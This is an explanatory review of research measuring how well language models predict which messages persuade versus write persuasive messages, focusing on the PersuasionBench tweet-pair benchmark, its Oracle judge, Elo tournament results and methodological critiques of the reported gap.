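# Measuring how persuasive language models are: predicting which messages persuade versus writing messages that do

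## What are simulative and generative persuasion?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do two different jobs in persuasion. Simulative persuasion is predicting how people will respond to a message, or which of several messages will move them more. Generative persuasion is writing the message, or holding the conversation, that changes what people think or do. Singh, Singla and colleagues (2025) use these terms in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*. Marketers and health agencies care about both because they want better messages. Regulators are concerned about manipulation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models commit to assessing, as Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) note in *LLM Persuasion Is in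 the Eye of the Evaluation*.

Suppose a cancer charity has two short appeals and can afford to send only one. It asks a model which will raise more money. This is a simulative task, and the model's answer is right or wrong, although nobody can tell which until someone sends both appeals to similar groups of people and counts the money. The charity then asks the model to write a new appeal. This is a generative task, which has no right answer, but the new appeal may raise more or less than the old ones did.

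Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested how well a language model writes persuasive messages. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and sixteen students with training in behavioural science write social media posts for six American cancer charities. Each of 658 participants then read six posts and divided a real ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. On average, a post by the model collected 14.2% of the bonus and a post by a student 12.7%. In a second experiment, with lay writers competing for a cash prize, the figures were 13.3% and 10.5%. So GPT-4.5 wrote slightly better appeals than these people did. Predicting which of the hundreds of posts would raise the most money is a different task and needs a separate test.

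### Persuasion as an effect on people

Dementaviciute and colleagues define persuasion as an intentional effort to influence someone's opinions, beliefs or behaviour through communication, whether by honest argument or manipulation. This definition includes efforts that fail, so to measure how persuasive a message is, researchers need to know its effect, which is the difference between what people think or do after receiving it and what they would have thought or done without it.

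Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the message. Asking people before and after they see it is not quite enough, because answers also change when people get bored, guess what the experimenter hopes to hear, or use the scale differently the second time. Researchers therefore usually choose at random who sees the message, which makes the two groups alike on average in everything else. The difference between the groups' average outcomes is the treatment effect. If average agreement with a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, is 62 among people who read an argument for it and 54 among people who did not, the treatment effect is 8 points.

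*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used this design. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation, and rated it again. They were randomly assigned to talk with a persuader or to chat with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political. Ordinary online workers moved agreement 4.7 points further than the neutral chat did, elite competitive debaters moved it 8.3 points further, and AI systems moved it further than either group. People in the neutral chat also answered the same questions and spent time in conversation, so neither can explain the difference.

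Some controls are weaker than this. *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (Anthropic, 2024) compared people's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, before and after they read an argument. As a control, it showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their ratings hardly changed. This rules out some careless answering. But people are less sure of their views on ethical guidelines for space exploration, one of the real topics, than on the freezing point of water. When people are unsure, their ratings may well change the second time they are asked, even if they haven't read an argument.

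### Attitudes, behaviour, engagement and ratings

A treatment effect is an effect on a particular outcome. Attitude change is movement in a person's stated view. Behaviour is what people do, such as giving money or signing a petition, and it usually requires more of them than moving a slider in an anonymous survey. Engagement means likes, clicks or views, which some benchmarks use as a stand-in for persuasion because platforms already record them. Perceived persuasiveness is how persuasive people say a message is, and they can rate a message as persuasive without changing their own view.

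It matters which of these a study uses. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk to British adults about real petitions. Compared with a neutral chat, the conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. However, the conditions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across fifteen combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was only 0.05. In the second experiment, a prompt that told the model to supply information about the issue was among the best of eight for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. There were few conditions, and all eight prompts raised signing by between 16.2 and 23.7 points, so there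 was little variation in which to find a correlation. Still, a prompt's effect on attitudes would have been a poor basis for choosing one for a petition drive.

In the charity experiments, Caffier and colleagues also had participants like or dislike each post and rate how convincing it was. Donations correlated with likes at 0.26 in the first experiment and 0.31 in the second, and with ratings at 0.34 and 0.38. These correlations match each person's rating of a post with the same person's donation, so they partly reflect differences between people. Religious participants, for instance, tended both to give more and to rate the posts higher. The correlations therefore can't show whether posts with higher average ratings also raise more on average, which is what a charity choosing between appeals needs to know. In the second experiment, posts tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity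 raised 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts, yet readers rated the model's tailored and generic posts almost identically, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7.

A small study by Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), *Sensed but Not Told*, suggests the same. A chatbot argued against the opinions of 24 participants, and in some conversations it had access to their heart rate and pupil size. After participants learned about the sensing, they rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but how far their attitudes moved towards its position did not measurably change. The disclosure always came halfway through the session, so tiredness could also explain the lower ratings.

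### Notation for the two abilities

The effect of a message depends on its wording as well as on who sends it to whom, where and when. Singh and colleagues describe a 1978 field experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which someone with five pages asked to use a photocopier and only the wording of the request varied. The bare request persuaded 60% of people, while 93% agreed when the person added that they needed to make copies, and 94% when the person said they were in a rush.

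Call the message m and its context c, where the context consists of the sender, the audience, the channel and the time. The Greek letter τ (tau) stands for the treatment effect:

τ(m, c) = average outcome of people who receive m in context c, minus average outcome of similar people who receive no message

When two messages share a context, subtracting one τ from the other cancels the no-message group, so the comparison doesn't require one. The photocopier experiment can therefore show that a reason added about 33 points without including a group that heard no request. The results for the charity posts are also differences between posts, because every participant saw appeals. They don't show how much any one post raised compared with no post.

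| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m | A message, or a whole conversation |
| c | The context: sender, audience, channel, time |
| τ(m, c) | The treatment effect of m in c, on a stated outcome |
| f(m, c) | A predictor's forecast of τ(m, c) |
| π | A writer, which produces messages for a given context |
| V(π) | The average τ of the messages that π produces |

A predictor f is good if its forecasts rank messages correctly or come close to the true values of τ, and a writer π is good if V(π) is high. Under these definitions, a model could be good at one task and poor at the other. Suppose four appeals raise 10, 20, 30 and 40 pence per reader. One model might rank all four correctly but write appeals that raise only 15 pence, while another might rank them no better than chance but write appeals that raise 45. The test of f measures how well a model distinguishes between messages written by others,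 including weak ones. V(π) depends only on what the model itself writes, so a model could write well without being able to identify why other people's appeals fail.

The scores also use different units, with prediction measured as a percentage of correct answers and writing as an amount of money or a number of points on an attitude scale. To say that a model writes better than it predicts, someone has to choose a baseline for each score, perhaps coin-flipping for prediction and human writers for writing, and the conclusion depends on that choice.

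V(π) also combines a model's skill at persuasion with its willingness to attempt it. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine automated persuasion tests on fifteen models and scored every refusal as zero. A model that refuses to write manipulative text therefore scores low on that test, even if it could write such text well. The score fairly describes how the model behaves in use, but it is a poor estimate of what the model could do if it complied.

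### Accuracy, correlation and Elo ratings

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which a predictor picks the message with the larger effect. Guessing gives 50%, or 33.3% if the task is instead to sort messages into three equally common classes. Some models tend to pick whichever option comes first, so Singh and colleagues present every pair in both orders. Accuracy counts all pairs equally, which can be misleading. Ranking the bare photocopier request above the one that mentions a rush counts as one error, even though their results differ by 34 percentage points. Mixing up the 93% and 94% versions also counts as one error, though a repeat of the experiment could easily reverse their order.

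Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely forecasts and real effects rise and fall together. The Pearson version measures how well a straight line describes the relationship, and the Spearman version compares only the two rank orders. An example of a low value is 0.25, the average Spearman correlation between the model rankings from the eight tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues found reliable. Across all nine tests, seven different models came first at least once. Correlation ignores scale, so forecasts of 10, 20 and 30 points correlate perfectly with real effects of 1, 2 and 3 points, even though they would badly mislead anyone planning a campaign. The average size of the forecast errors reveals this problem.

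Elo ratings come from chess and suit writers better than predictors. Two writers produce competing messages, a judge picks the winner, and the winner takes rating points from the loser. Only the difference between ratings means anything. A lead of d points corresponds to an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

which is 64% for a lead of 100 points. In the contests that Singh and colleagues ran, GPT-4o led GPT-4 by 38 points, or a 55% win rate, and GPT-3.5 by 160 points, or 71%. A rating carries no information about how much better the winning messages were, since a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. It also depends entirely on the judge, who may be a person or another model.

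### A model's own susceptibility

Language models can also be persuaded. In *Persuade Me if You Can*, Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) had models argue with one another, taking turns as persuader and listener. The listener rates its agreement with a claim from 1 to 5 at the start and end, and the score is the change divided by the largest possible change in that direction. Moving from 2 to 4 covers two of three possible steps and scores 0.67, while moving from 4 to 3 scores −0.33. A model's average score as persuader is its effectiveness, and its average score as listener is its susceptibility. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o were about equally effective, but GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant to misinformation.

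*Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar result for morally ambiguous decisions. Models differed far more in how easily they were persuaded than in how well they persuaded others. The two most easily persuaded models changed their original choice in almost half of the scenarios.

In simulative persuasion, a model predicts how other people will respond to a message, for example by picking the appeal that will raise more money. Susceptibility is how easily the model itself is persuaded, as when it reports whether an appeal has convinced it. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases the model reads a message and gives a verdict, but a model that is hard to persuade might still predict accurately what would persuade other people. Researchers who use a model as a simulated listener, in place of a human participant, assume that its own response will match people's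 responses.

### The premise that connects writing and predicting

Singh and colleagues, most of them at Adobe's Media and Data Science Research group, introduced the terms "simulative persuasion" and "generative persuasion" in an October 2024 preprint and published the work at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. They argue that a persuasion benchmark should test prediction because "a model that can generate persuasive language should have simulation capabilities as well", so that it can evaluate what it has written. Similarly, a person revising a fundraising letter compares drafts, and preferring one means predicting that it will work better. This premise does not imply the reverse, that a model that predicts well can also write persuasively.

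Results on their own benchmark, PersuasionBench, do not fit the premise well, since most models did barely better than chance at predicting and much better at writing. Anthropic had already found something similar in 2024. Claude 3 Opus wrote arguments about as persuasive as those of human writers, but when models evaluated the arguments, their scores did not correlate well with people's judgements. Anthropic suggested several possible reasons. Models may lack the social understanding that the task needs, which would count against the premise. They may also favour their own arguments, or agree too readily with whatever they read. This last tendency, susceptibility, could make a model's scores inaccurate even if the model could predict people's reactions quite well when asked about them directly.

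## How does PersuasionBench test the two abilities, and what did it find?

PersuasionBench uses tweets from companies and measures their success by likes. Companies often post nearly the same message twice in different words, and sometimes one version gets far more likes. In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh and colleagues treat such pairs as natural experiments, meaning comparisons that resemble an experiment but weren't set up by researchers. The wording differs, but the sender, followers and platform are the same and the dates are close together. Researchers can test prediction by asking a model which version got more likes, and test writing by asking it to rewrite the version that got fewer.

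### From company tweets to pairs

Singh and colleagues started with 10,135 Twitter accounts of businesses and searched for related accounts, such as Adobe Photoshop for Adobe. An earlier project had collected the tweets that companies posted from 2007 until January 2023, when Twitter closed the interface that researchers used to download them. The filters removed most of these tweets.

| Step | Tweets left |
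|---|---|
| All tweets, 2007 to January 2023 | 168 million |
| Remove replies | 79 million |
| Remove tweets from before 2015 | 46 million |
| Remove tweets of fewer than five words | 22.2 million |
| Remove tweets with fewer than four likes | 13.2 million |
| Remove accounts with news links in over 20% of their tweets, more than 10 tweets a day or fewer than 100 tweets in total | 8.9 million |
| Remove accounts that don't belong to a company or similar organisation | 3.9 million |

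The collection goes back to 2007, but the pairs contain only tweets from 2015 onwards because Singh and colleagues wanted the language to be reasonably current. They removed news accounts because likes for news depend heavily on when it comes out. The remaining tweets come from 2,245 accounts, including a few charities and campaign groups such as UNICEF and Greenpeace.

Two tweets form a pair if the same account posted them within 45 days of each other, they have similar meanings, and their likes differ by at least 40 percentiles. For example, a tweet at the 30th percentile for likes can be paired with a more-liked tweet only if that tweet is at the 70th percentile or above. This excludes pairs separated by only a few likes.

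Singh and colleagues measured similarity of meaning with a language model that turns each tweet into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to tweets with similar meanings. They compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Some kinds of pair need a similarity above 0.8, while others need only 0.6 if the two tweets also share much of their wording. The tweets in a pair must differ by at least five characters, and no tweet can appear in more than 20 pairs.

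*Measuring and Improving Persuasive Abilities of Generative Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2024) divides the resulting 1.579 million tweet pairs into eight types. In two types, totaling 428,000 pairs, neither tweet has an image and only the text changes. The largest type has 701,000 pairs in which one or both tweets have an image. In the remaining types, the stronger tweet may add an image, swap one image for another, or highlight a different part of the same linked web page. The models receive written captions instead of the images.

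One pair comes from Dell's account for India. On 11 December 2020, it tweeted an ad for Dell's remote-work products, calling them "purpose-built solutions that meet their specific needs", where "their" refers to employees at home. The tweet got 8 likes. At the same time the next day, the account advertised the same products with the line "Protect your employees working from home as if they were in the office" and got 362 likes.

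Other pairs match less closely. On 10 August 2018, Greenpeace New Zealand tweeted about "a win for our oceans" with a hashtag about banning plastic bags, and the tweet got 14 likes. Eighteen days later, it tweeted about another win for the oceans, this time on seabed mining, and that tweet got 356 likes.

Likes also depend on when a tweet goes out. In the unfiltered data, hour and day of the week explained about 11% of the variation in an account's likes. After all the filters, they explained 1.3%, and the number of days between the two tweets in a pair was almost unrelated to the difference in likes (correlation −0.006). So timing probably explains little of the difference in likes within a typical pair, though the two tweets could still differ in other ways, such as paid promotion.

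### Predicting which tweet got more likes

In the simpler prediction task, the model picks which of two tweets got more likes. Singh and colleagues call this comparative transsuasion, from "transsuasion", their word for rewriting a message to get a better response while keeping the sender, audience, time and channel fixed. The model is given a description of the account, both texts and both dates, and is told that one tweet did much better than the other. It must answer with only A or B, so it can't reason in writing first.

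In the second task, behaviour simulation, the model sees a single tweet and places it in one of three bands based on likes in a month: low (the bottom 30% of tweets), medium (the next 50%) or high (the top 20%). The model doesn't receive these cutoffs. When it has no examples to learn from, it gets only verbal descriptions of the bands, such as "minimal engagement" for the low band.

Both tasks have three test sets. One contains tweets from accounts that Singh and colleagues kept out of their training data, another contains tweets from after a cut-off date, and the third is a random sample. For picking between two tweets, the sets contain about 8,000, 13,000 and 9,000 pairs. Separating test data from training data matters most for the models that Singh and colleagues trained, because outsiders can't check whether a commercial model such as GPT-4 was trained on some of these tweets.

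Five general models available in 2024 took the tests. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are successive OpenAI models, LLaMA-3-70B is an open model from Meta, and Vicuna-1.5-13B is a much smaller open model. Each model took the tests with and without worked examples in the prompt. GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA were given ten examples, and GPT-3.5 and Vicuna were given five. The table shows each model's average accuracy over the three test sets.

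| Model | Better tweet, unaided | Better tweet, with examples | Right band, unaided | Right band, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3% | 61.2% | 42.6% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4 | 53.0% | 55.7% | 37.4% | 40.2% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 50.4% | 52.8% | 37.5% | 38.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.5% | 50.6% | 31.7% | 35.6% |
| Vicuna-1.5-13B | 43.4% | 50.6% | 33.4% | 35.0% |
| Chance | 50% | 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

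Singh and colleagues describe most models as barely above random, which is fair for four of the five. GPT-4o did somewhat better. With ten examples, it picked the better tweet 62% of the time on the random sample and on new accounts, and 60% of the time on later dates. Each set has thousands of pairs, so its lead over chance is very unlikely to be luck. The accuracy is still modest, especially since the pairs leave out all the close calls.

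Without examples, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna scored well below 50%. A model that guesses or always picks the first option should score about 50%, because every pair appears in both orders. Either the two models tended to prefer the less-liked tweet, or some of their answers counted as wrong for another reason, such as not being a plain A or B. With five examples, both rose to about 50%.

Singh and colleagues do not report a human score on their own pairs, but they cite earlier research in which people did little better than chance at predicting things like which tweet would spread further. They also looked at more than 1,000 advertisements that marketers at a Fortune 500 company ran over a year, with a total budget of over $10 million. If the marketers could tell which advertisements would work, they would presumably spend more on those. The correlations between budget and five measures of performance,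 including clicks and cost per purchase, ranged from 0.04 to 0.21. This is weak evidence about human prediction, since marketers may spend more on an advertisement because the product matters to the company, regardless of its wording.

### Writing a tweet that gets more likes

The main writing task, generative transsuasion, uses the same pairs. The model receives only the weaker tweet, with the account and the date, and rewrites it to get more likes. The instructions depend on the type of pair. For a paraphrase, the model should stay close to the original. Other types let it add an image, described in words, or choose a different point from the linked web page. The prompt can also include a few of the account's well-liked tweets as examples.

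The rewrites are often small changes of tone. National Geographic's magazine opened a promotion for a list of holiday destinations with "Looking to escape the chill the changing seasons bring?" A model with no special training for the task changed the opening to "Chilly weather got you down?" and kept the rest much the same.

In a second task, content simulation, the model writes a tweet based on keywords, a description of an image or a summary of a web page. By design, the model should also get a target number of likes and write a tweet to match. However, in the prompts that Singh and colleagues published, the model gets no target and is told only to maximise engagement. With these prompts, the task tests whether a model can write a popular tweet, not whether it can aim for a particular level of popularity.

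In a third task, transcreation, the model adapts a tweet for a different audience. Large companies run separate accounts for different countries, such as Samsung India and Samsung Kenya, and sometimes post similar messages on several of them. The model rewrites a tweet from one account for the followers of another. Singh and colleagues collected 135,000 pairs of similar tweets for this task.

Scoring rewrites is harder than scoring predictions because there are many ways to improve a tweet. One method is to count how many words a model's rewrite shares with the stronger tweet that the company posted. On BLEU-1, a common measure of this kind, GPT-4 scored 37 out of 100 when refining text-only tweets, LLaMA-3-70B scored 34, GPT-3.5 scored 31 and Vicuna scored 20. But a rewrite that shares no words with the company's stronger tweet would score zero, even though it could do just as well or better.

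### The Oracle and the tournament

Nobody posted the rewrites on Twitter, so they have no likes to count. Singh and colleagues therefore trained a model, which they call the Oracle, to estimate how many likes the rewrites would have got. It is a version of Vicuna-1.5-13B with further training on the whole dataset, including the tweets in the test sets, because they wanted it to have the best information available. On real pairs, the Oracle picked the more-liked tweet 81 to 82% of the time, and it placed single tweets in the right band 66 to 69% of the time. That is far better than any of the general models, but the Oracle still got nearly one pair in five wrong even though its training data included the test tweets.

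PersuasionArena consists of a tournament and some further tasks. In the tournament, models write competing versions of a tweet, the Oracle picks the one it predicts will do better, and the results count toward the models' Elo ratings.

They also entered the companies' own tweets as two extra players, so that the ratings would show how good the models were as well as how they ranked against each other. The weak tweet of each pair is the baseline, and a model rated below it has made things worse. The strong tweet is the topline, which represents what a company achieved when a message did well. The table shows average ratings for models with three to five examples in the prompt, and the win rates those ratings imply.

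| Player | Average Elo | Expected wins against weak tweets | Expected wins against strong tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong tweets (topline) | 1357 | 90% | – |
| GPT-4o | 1251 | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 1213 | 79% | 30% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 1187 | 77% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1092 | 66% | 18% |
| Weak tweets (baseline) | 979 | – | 10% |
| Vicuna-1.5-13B | 877 | 36% | 6% |

Four of the five models improved the weak tweets more often than not, while the fifth, Vicuna, usually made them worse. GPT-4o closed 272 points of the 378-point gap between the weak and strong tweets. These figures are the basis for the claim that models write much better than they predict. The Oracle judged GPT-4's version better than the weak tweet about four times in five, but GPT-4 picked the better of two tweets only slightly more often than chance.

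The abstract of *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* reverses one of these results. It gives GPT-4o a loss rate of only 36% against "the best human persuader", but the ratings imply that GPT-4o loses about 65% of those contests, and the main text gives the human side a 64% chance of winning. The "best human persuader" is the strong tweet of each pair, which did well by its own account's standards but may not have been written by an outstanding marketer.

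GPT-4o came closest to the strong tweets when it had material to work from. When it wrote from keywords, a web page or an image description, it trailed them by 18 to 39 points, so it would win 44 to 47% of the time. It did about as well when it rewrote a tweet and could draw on a linked web page. On the task with the most pairs, which was refining a tweet that might include images, it trailed by 173 points and would win 27% of the time.

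The models ranked in almost the same order at writing persuasive messages as at predicting which messages persuade. GPT-4o was best at both, followed by GPT-4, LLaMA-3-70B and then GPT-3.5. Vicuna was last in writing and last or nearly last in prediction. Most of the models predicted poorly, though, and five models are too few to say much about how the two abilities relate in general.

### Weak tweets improve and strong ones get worse

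An average rating can hide big differences between kinds of tweets, so Singh and colleagues sorted original tweets into low, medium and high bands by likes. They had models rewrite the tweets and used the Oracle to compare each rewrite with its original. They give scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but not for GPT-4o. The scores appear to be the percentage of tweets that improved minus the percentage that got worse.

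| Model | Low-liked tweets | Medium | High-liked tweets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, unaided | +31 | +15 | −35 | +4 |
| GPT-3.5, five examples | +38 | +16 | −24 | +10 |
| GPT-4, unaided | +44 | +23 | −27 | +13 |
| GPT-4, five examples | +47 | +28 | −20 | +18 |

Both models improved weak and middling tweets and made strong ones worse. Examples helped in every band, but strong tweets still got worse. This is perhaps unsurprising, because a strong tweet leaves less room for improvement and a rewrite can easily lose whatever made it work. A human editor who had to change every draft might have the same problem.

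A company that passed every draft through GPT-4 would improve the poor ones and spoil some of the best. It would do better to send GPT-4 only the weak drafts, but then someone has to identify those before they are posted, which is the prediction task. GPT-4 placed tweets in the right band only 37 to 40% of the time, so in this setting poor prediction would limit how much GPT-4's rewriting could help.

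Repeated rewriting doesn't solve this either. Singh and colleagues fed tweets back to GPT-4 for further improvement and counted the rounds that the Oracle scored as successful. GPT-4 averaged 0.51 successful rounds per tweet when they stopped at the first failure, and 1.11 when they allowed three failures in a row before stopping. Allowing more made no difference. A second round of rewriting slightly lowered GPT-4's average tournament rating, from 1213 to 1191.

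### Tests beyond likes on Twitter

Singh and colleagues also ran several smaller tests to see whether their results held for other outcomes. One uses 2,187 posts from a large company's marketing blog. From a post's title, author, date and similar details, the model predicts whether the post will get a low, medium or high number of views, and whether readers will stay on the page for a short, medium or long time. With ten examples by the same author, GPT-4 got the views right 70% of the time and the reading time right 50% of the time, against a stated chance level of 33%. LLaMA-3-70B scored 66% and 46%. The scores for views are much higher than the same models' scores for tweets. The examples may explain part of the difference, since ten earlier posts by an author give a good idea of how many readers that author usually gets.

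In another test, the model predicts whether a user voted a social media caption up or down. The captions came from a caption-writing app that a company had released to more than 20,000 of its users. GPT-4o predicted 60% of the votes correctly without examples and 65% with five, while LLaMA-3-70B rose from 51% to 64% and GPT-3.5 stayed near 50%. Users were voting on captions for their own posts, so the votes reflect whether they liked the captions and don't measure whether the captions persuaded anyone else.

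The closest test to persuasion in the usual sense reuses data from Anthropic's 2024 experiment. The model receives a person's first rating of a claim and the argument the person then read, and predicts the second rating. GPT-4o's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the real ratings, compared with 0.30 for LLaMA-3-70B, 0.23 for GPT-4, 0.14 for GPT-3.5 and 0.07 for Vicuna. But a person's second rating is usually close to the first, so a model could do well on this measure by repeating the first rating, even if it can't predict which arguments work.

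In the last of these tests, the model sees a tweet and picks the account that posted it. When all ten options belonged to the same brand, GPT-4o was right 59% of the time with five examples and GPT-4 58%, compared with 10% for guessing. When the options were random accounts, both were right at least 95% of the time. So these models can recognise the style a company uses for a particular audience, which is useful for adapting a message, but the test doesn't measure whether they can predict how that audience will respond.

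Singh and colleagues report that the ranking of models in their tournament agrees fairly well with the rankings on these other tests. Kendall's tau is 0.69, which means that about 85% of pairs of models are in the same order. The researchers take this as a sign that their framework measures persuasion more broadly and not just likes. But most of the extra tests measure prediction or recognition, and none of them has people read and respond to what the models wrote, so the agreement gives little direct support to the writing scores.

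### Newer models

All of these scores are for models available in 2024. Singh and colleagues also trained their own models on the tweets, which scored higher on both abilities, but those too started from Vicuna. They invited other researchers to contribute, and Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion Arena*, set up an online leaderboard for the tournament, but there seems to be no published rerun of the full benchmark on newer models.

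Rerunning the prediction tasks would be fairly simple because it requires only the tweets, prompts and like counts. Rerunning the tournament would require the same Oracle and opponents to make the new ratings comparable with the old ones. Researchers would also have to consider whether a newer model's training data included the tweets, which all date from before February 2023.

Results from other persuasion tests can't tell us how well newer models would predict or write persuasive messages on PersuasionBench, so someone would have to run them on it. Dementaviciute and colleagues tested fifteen models, including much newer ones such as GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude-Fable-5.1. Two tests of general ability ranked the models in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.87, but the persuasion tests agreed with one another far less. Persuasion tests that scored the same kind of outcome agreed no better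 than tests that scored different kinds.

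## How much of the benchmark's gap comes from the way it was measured?

A large part of the gap probably comes from the way it was measured. Singh and colleagues score predictions against real likes, but they score rewrites with another model, the Oracle, and they give the rewriting models an easy starting point. GPT-4o still writes better than it predicts on most comparisons, but the difference is smaller than "barely above random" and "much better" suggest.

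### Putting both scores on one scale

Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%, while an Elo rating has no natural zero. One way to compare the two is to choose a low point and a high point on each scale and calculate how much of the distance a model covers. For prediction, the low point is guessing. A rough high point is the Oracle, which picked the more-liked tweet in 82.3% of pairs in the random sample. GPT-4o picked it in 57.1% of pairs without examples and 62.1% with ten:

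(57.1 − 50) / (82.3 − 50) = 22%

(62.1 − 50) / (82.3 − 50) = 37%

For writing, the low point is the average rating of the weak tweets (979) and the high point is that of the strong tweets (1357). GPT-4o's rating was 1251:

(1251 − 979) / (1357 − 979) = 72%

GPT-4o had examples in its prompt when it wrote, so the fairer comparison is between 37% and 72%. The other models show a similar pattern, except Vicuna, which made tweets worse.

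| Model, with examples | Distance covered in prediction | Distance covered in writing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 19% | 62% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 13% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 | 5% | 30% |
| Vicuna-1.5-13B | 0% | −27% |

These percentages are not strictly comparable, because writing and prediction have different kinds of upper reference point. For writing, it is a set of strong tweets, which a writer can beat. Models trained by Singh and colleagues did so on two of the twelve writing tasks, by 2 and 14 points. Prediction accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and the best achievable score is unknown. The Oracle's 82% could be too high as a ceiling, since its training data included the test tweets, or too low, since a better predictor may exist. Memorising the test tweets seems to have helped it only a little, because a model with similar training but without those tweets scored 80.9% on the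 same sample.

The choice of unit also matters. GPT-4o covers 82% of the distance when writing is measured by expected wins against weak tweets, but 63% when the opponents are strong tweets. The kind of rewriting matters even more. GPT-4o covers 94% of the distance when it can draw on a linked web page, but 60% and 70% on the two text-only tasks, which are the most similar to choosing between two texts.

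### The 36% figure

The same ratings show that the abstract of *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* is wrong to give GPT-4o a loss rate of only 36% against the strong tweets. They lead GPT-4o by 1357 − 1251 = 106 points, so their expected win rate is

1 / (1 + 10^(−106/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.543) = 65%

GPT-4o therefore wins only about 35% of these contests, so the abstract seems to swap wins and losses. To lose only 36%, GPT-4o would need a rating of about 1457, 100 points above the strong tweets, and no player in the tournament came near that. The October 2024 preprint of *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* has the same ratings but not the 36% claim, so the researchers probably introduced the mistake when they revised the abstract.

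### Rewriting starts from tweets that did badly

In the main writing task, models rewrite only the weaker tweet of each pair, which is at least 40 percentiles below the other. An ordinary tweet would usually beat it, so a model can beat most of the originals by rewriting them as average tweets. That takes less skill than readers would expect from a model described as "persuasive".

In the separate test, GPT-4 rewrote tweets from all three bands, which gives an idea of how much this matters. With five examples, it scored +47 on low-liked tweets but averaged only +18 across the bands. If the score is the percentage of tweets that improved minus the percentage that got worse, and every tweet did one or the other, GPT-4 improved about 74% of the low-liked tweets but only 59% on average. Weighting the bands by size raises the average to 62%. When GPT-4 had to pick the better of two real tweets,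 it was right 56% of the time.

An improvement rate and an accuracy are different measures, but a model acting at random might score around 50% on either. GPT-4 scores 9 to 12 points above that level in writing and 6 points above it in prediction. So for GPT-4, most of the gap disappears when the rewriting doesn't start from tweets that had already failed. Singh and colleagues don't report these scores for GPT-4o.

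### A predictor of likes as the judge

The Oracle predicts likes, so the writing scores depend on its own simulative persuasion. This treats the two abilities unequally. A well-written tweet can do badly because of bad luck, such as a big news story on the same day, which counts against a model that correctly judged its wording. Rewrites are never posted, so this kind of bad luck can't lower their scores.

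The Oracle's accuracy of 82% was also measured on real company tweets with very different numbers of likes. Two models' rewrites of the same tweet are probably closer in quality, and the Oracle wasn't trained on text of that kind. It is likely to be less accurate on them, though nobody can check this without posting the rewrites.

The Oracle could reward style. It learned which features of company tweets go with more likes, but a feature can go with likes without causing them. Suppose companies tend to write "Discover" in tweets about big launches, which get many likes anyway. The Oracle might then give a higher score to any tweet that contains "Discover", and a model that adds the word to an advertisement for an ordinary shoe would win contests even if the word earned no extra likes. Singh and colleagues published eight rewrites by a model with no special training for the task. Four of them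 contain the word "Discover", which none of the originals did. This shows that a model's rewrites can share a pattern that a judge might reward repeatedly, though it doesn't show that the Oracle rewards this word.

Singh and colleagues found that hashtags, emojis and positive or negative sentiment could not explain the difference between weak and strong tweets or between weak tweets and rewrites. This makes it less likely that the scoring simply rewards these features, but it doesn't rule out a preference for certain phrases or a certain tone.

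Training the Oracle on the test tweets creates another problem, because it may have learned how each tweet performed. That would lower the weak tweet's score relative to any rewrite and make the strong tweet harder to beat. Singh and colleagues reply that the Oracle is meant to judge under ideal conditions, and that its rankings agree with other tests. But data on how the real tweets performed doesn't help it judge a rewrite that has never been posted.

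The tournament ratings put strong tweets 378 points ahead of weak ones, which means strong tweets should win 90% of the time. When the Oracle compared real pairs directly, it picked the more-liked tweet only about 82% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 263 points. The ratings may therefore exaggerate the differences between players, so any win rate calculated from them is approximate.

The Oracle may also favour models that resemble it. Singh and colleagues' own competing models started from Vicuna, as the Oracle did, and they trained the Oracle with the method that had worked best for those models. The best of them was rated 1304, ahead of GPT-4o. In tests without the Oracle as judge, GPT-4o was slightly ahead. It predicted 65% of users' votes on captions, against 63% for their best model, and its correlation with the ratings in Anthropic's experiment was 0.51, against 0.47.

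Favouritism could explain this result, but so could their models having become specialists in tweets. They did predict real likes with about 79% accuracy, far better than GPT-4o. GPT-4o didn't have this training, so favouritism would affect its rank more than the gap between its own two scores.

### What else differs within a pair

The pairs are meant to isolate the effect of wording. When asked about other causes, Singh and colleagues point to their rules for matching tweets by account, date and meaning, which rule out many of those causes but not all. GPT-4o checked a sample of real pairs and found the facts consistent in 88.3% of them, so the tweets in more than one pair in ten may differ in what they report as well as in their wording.

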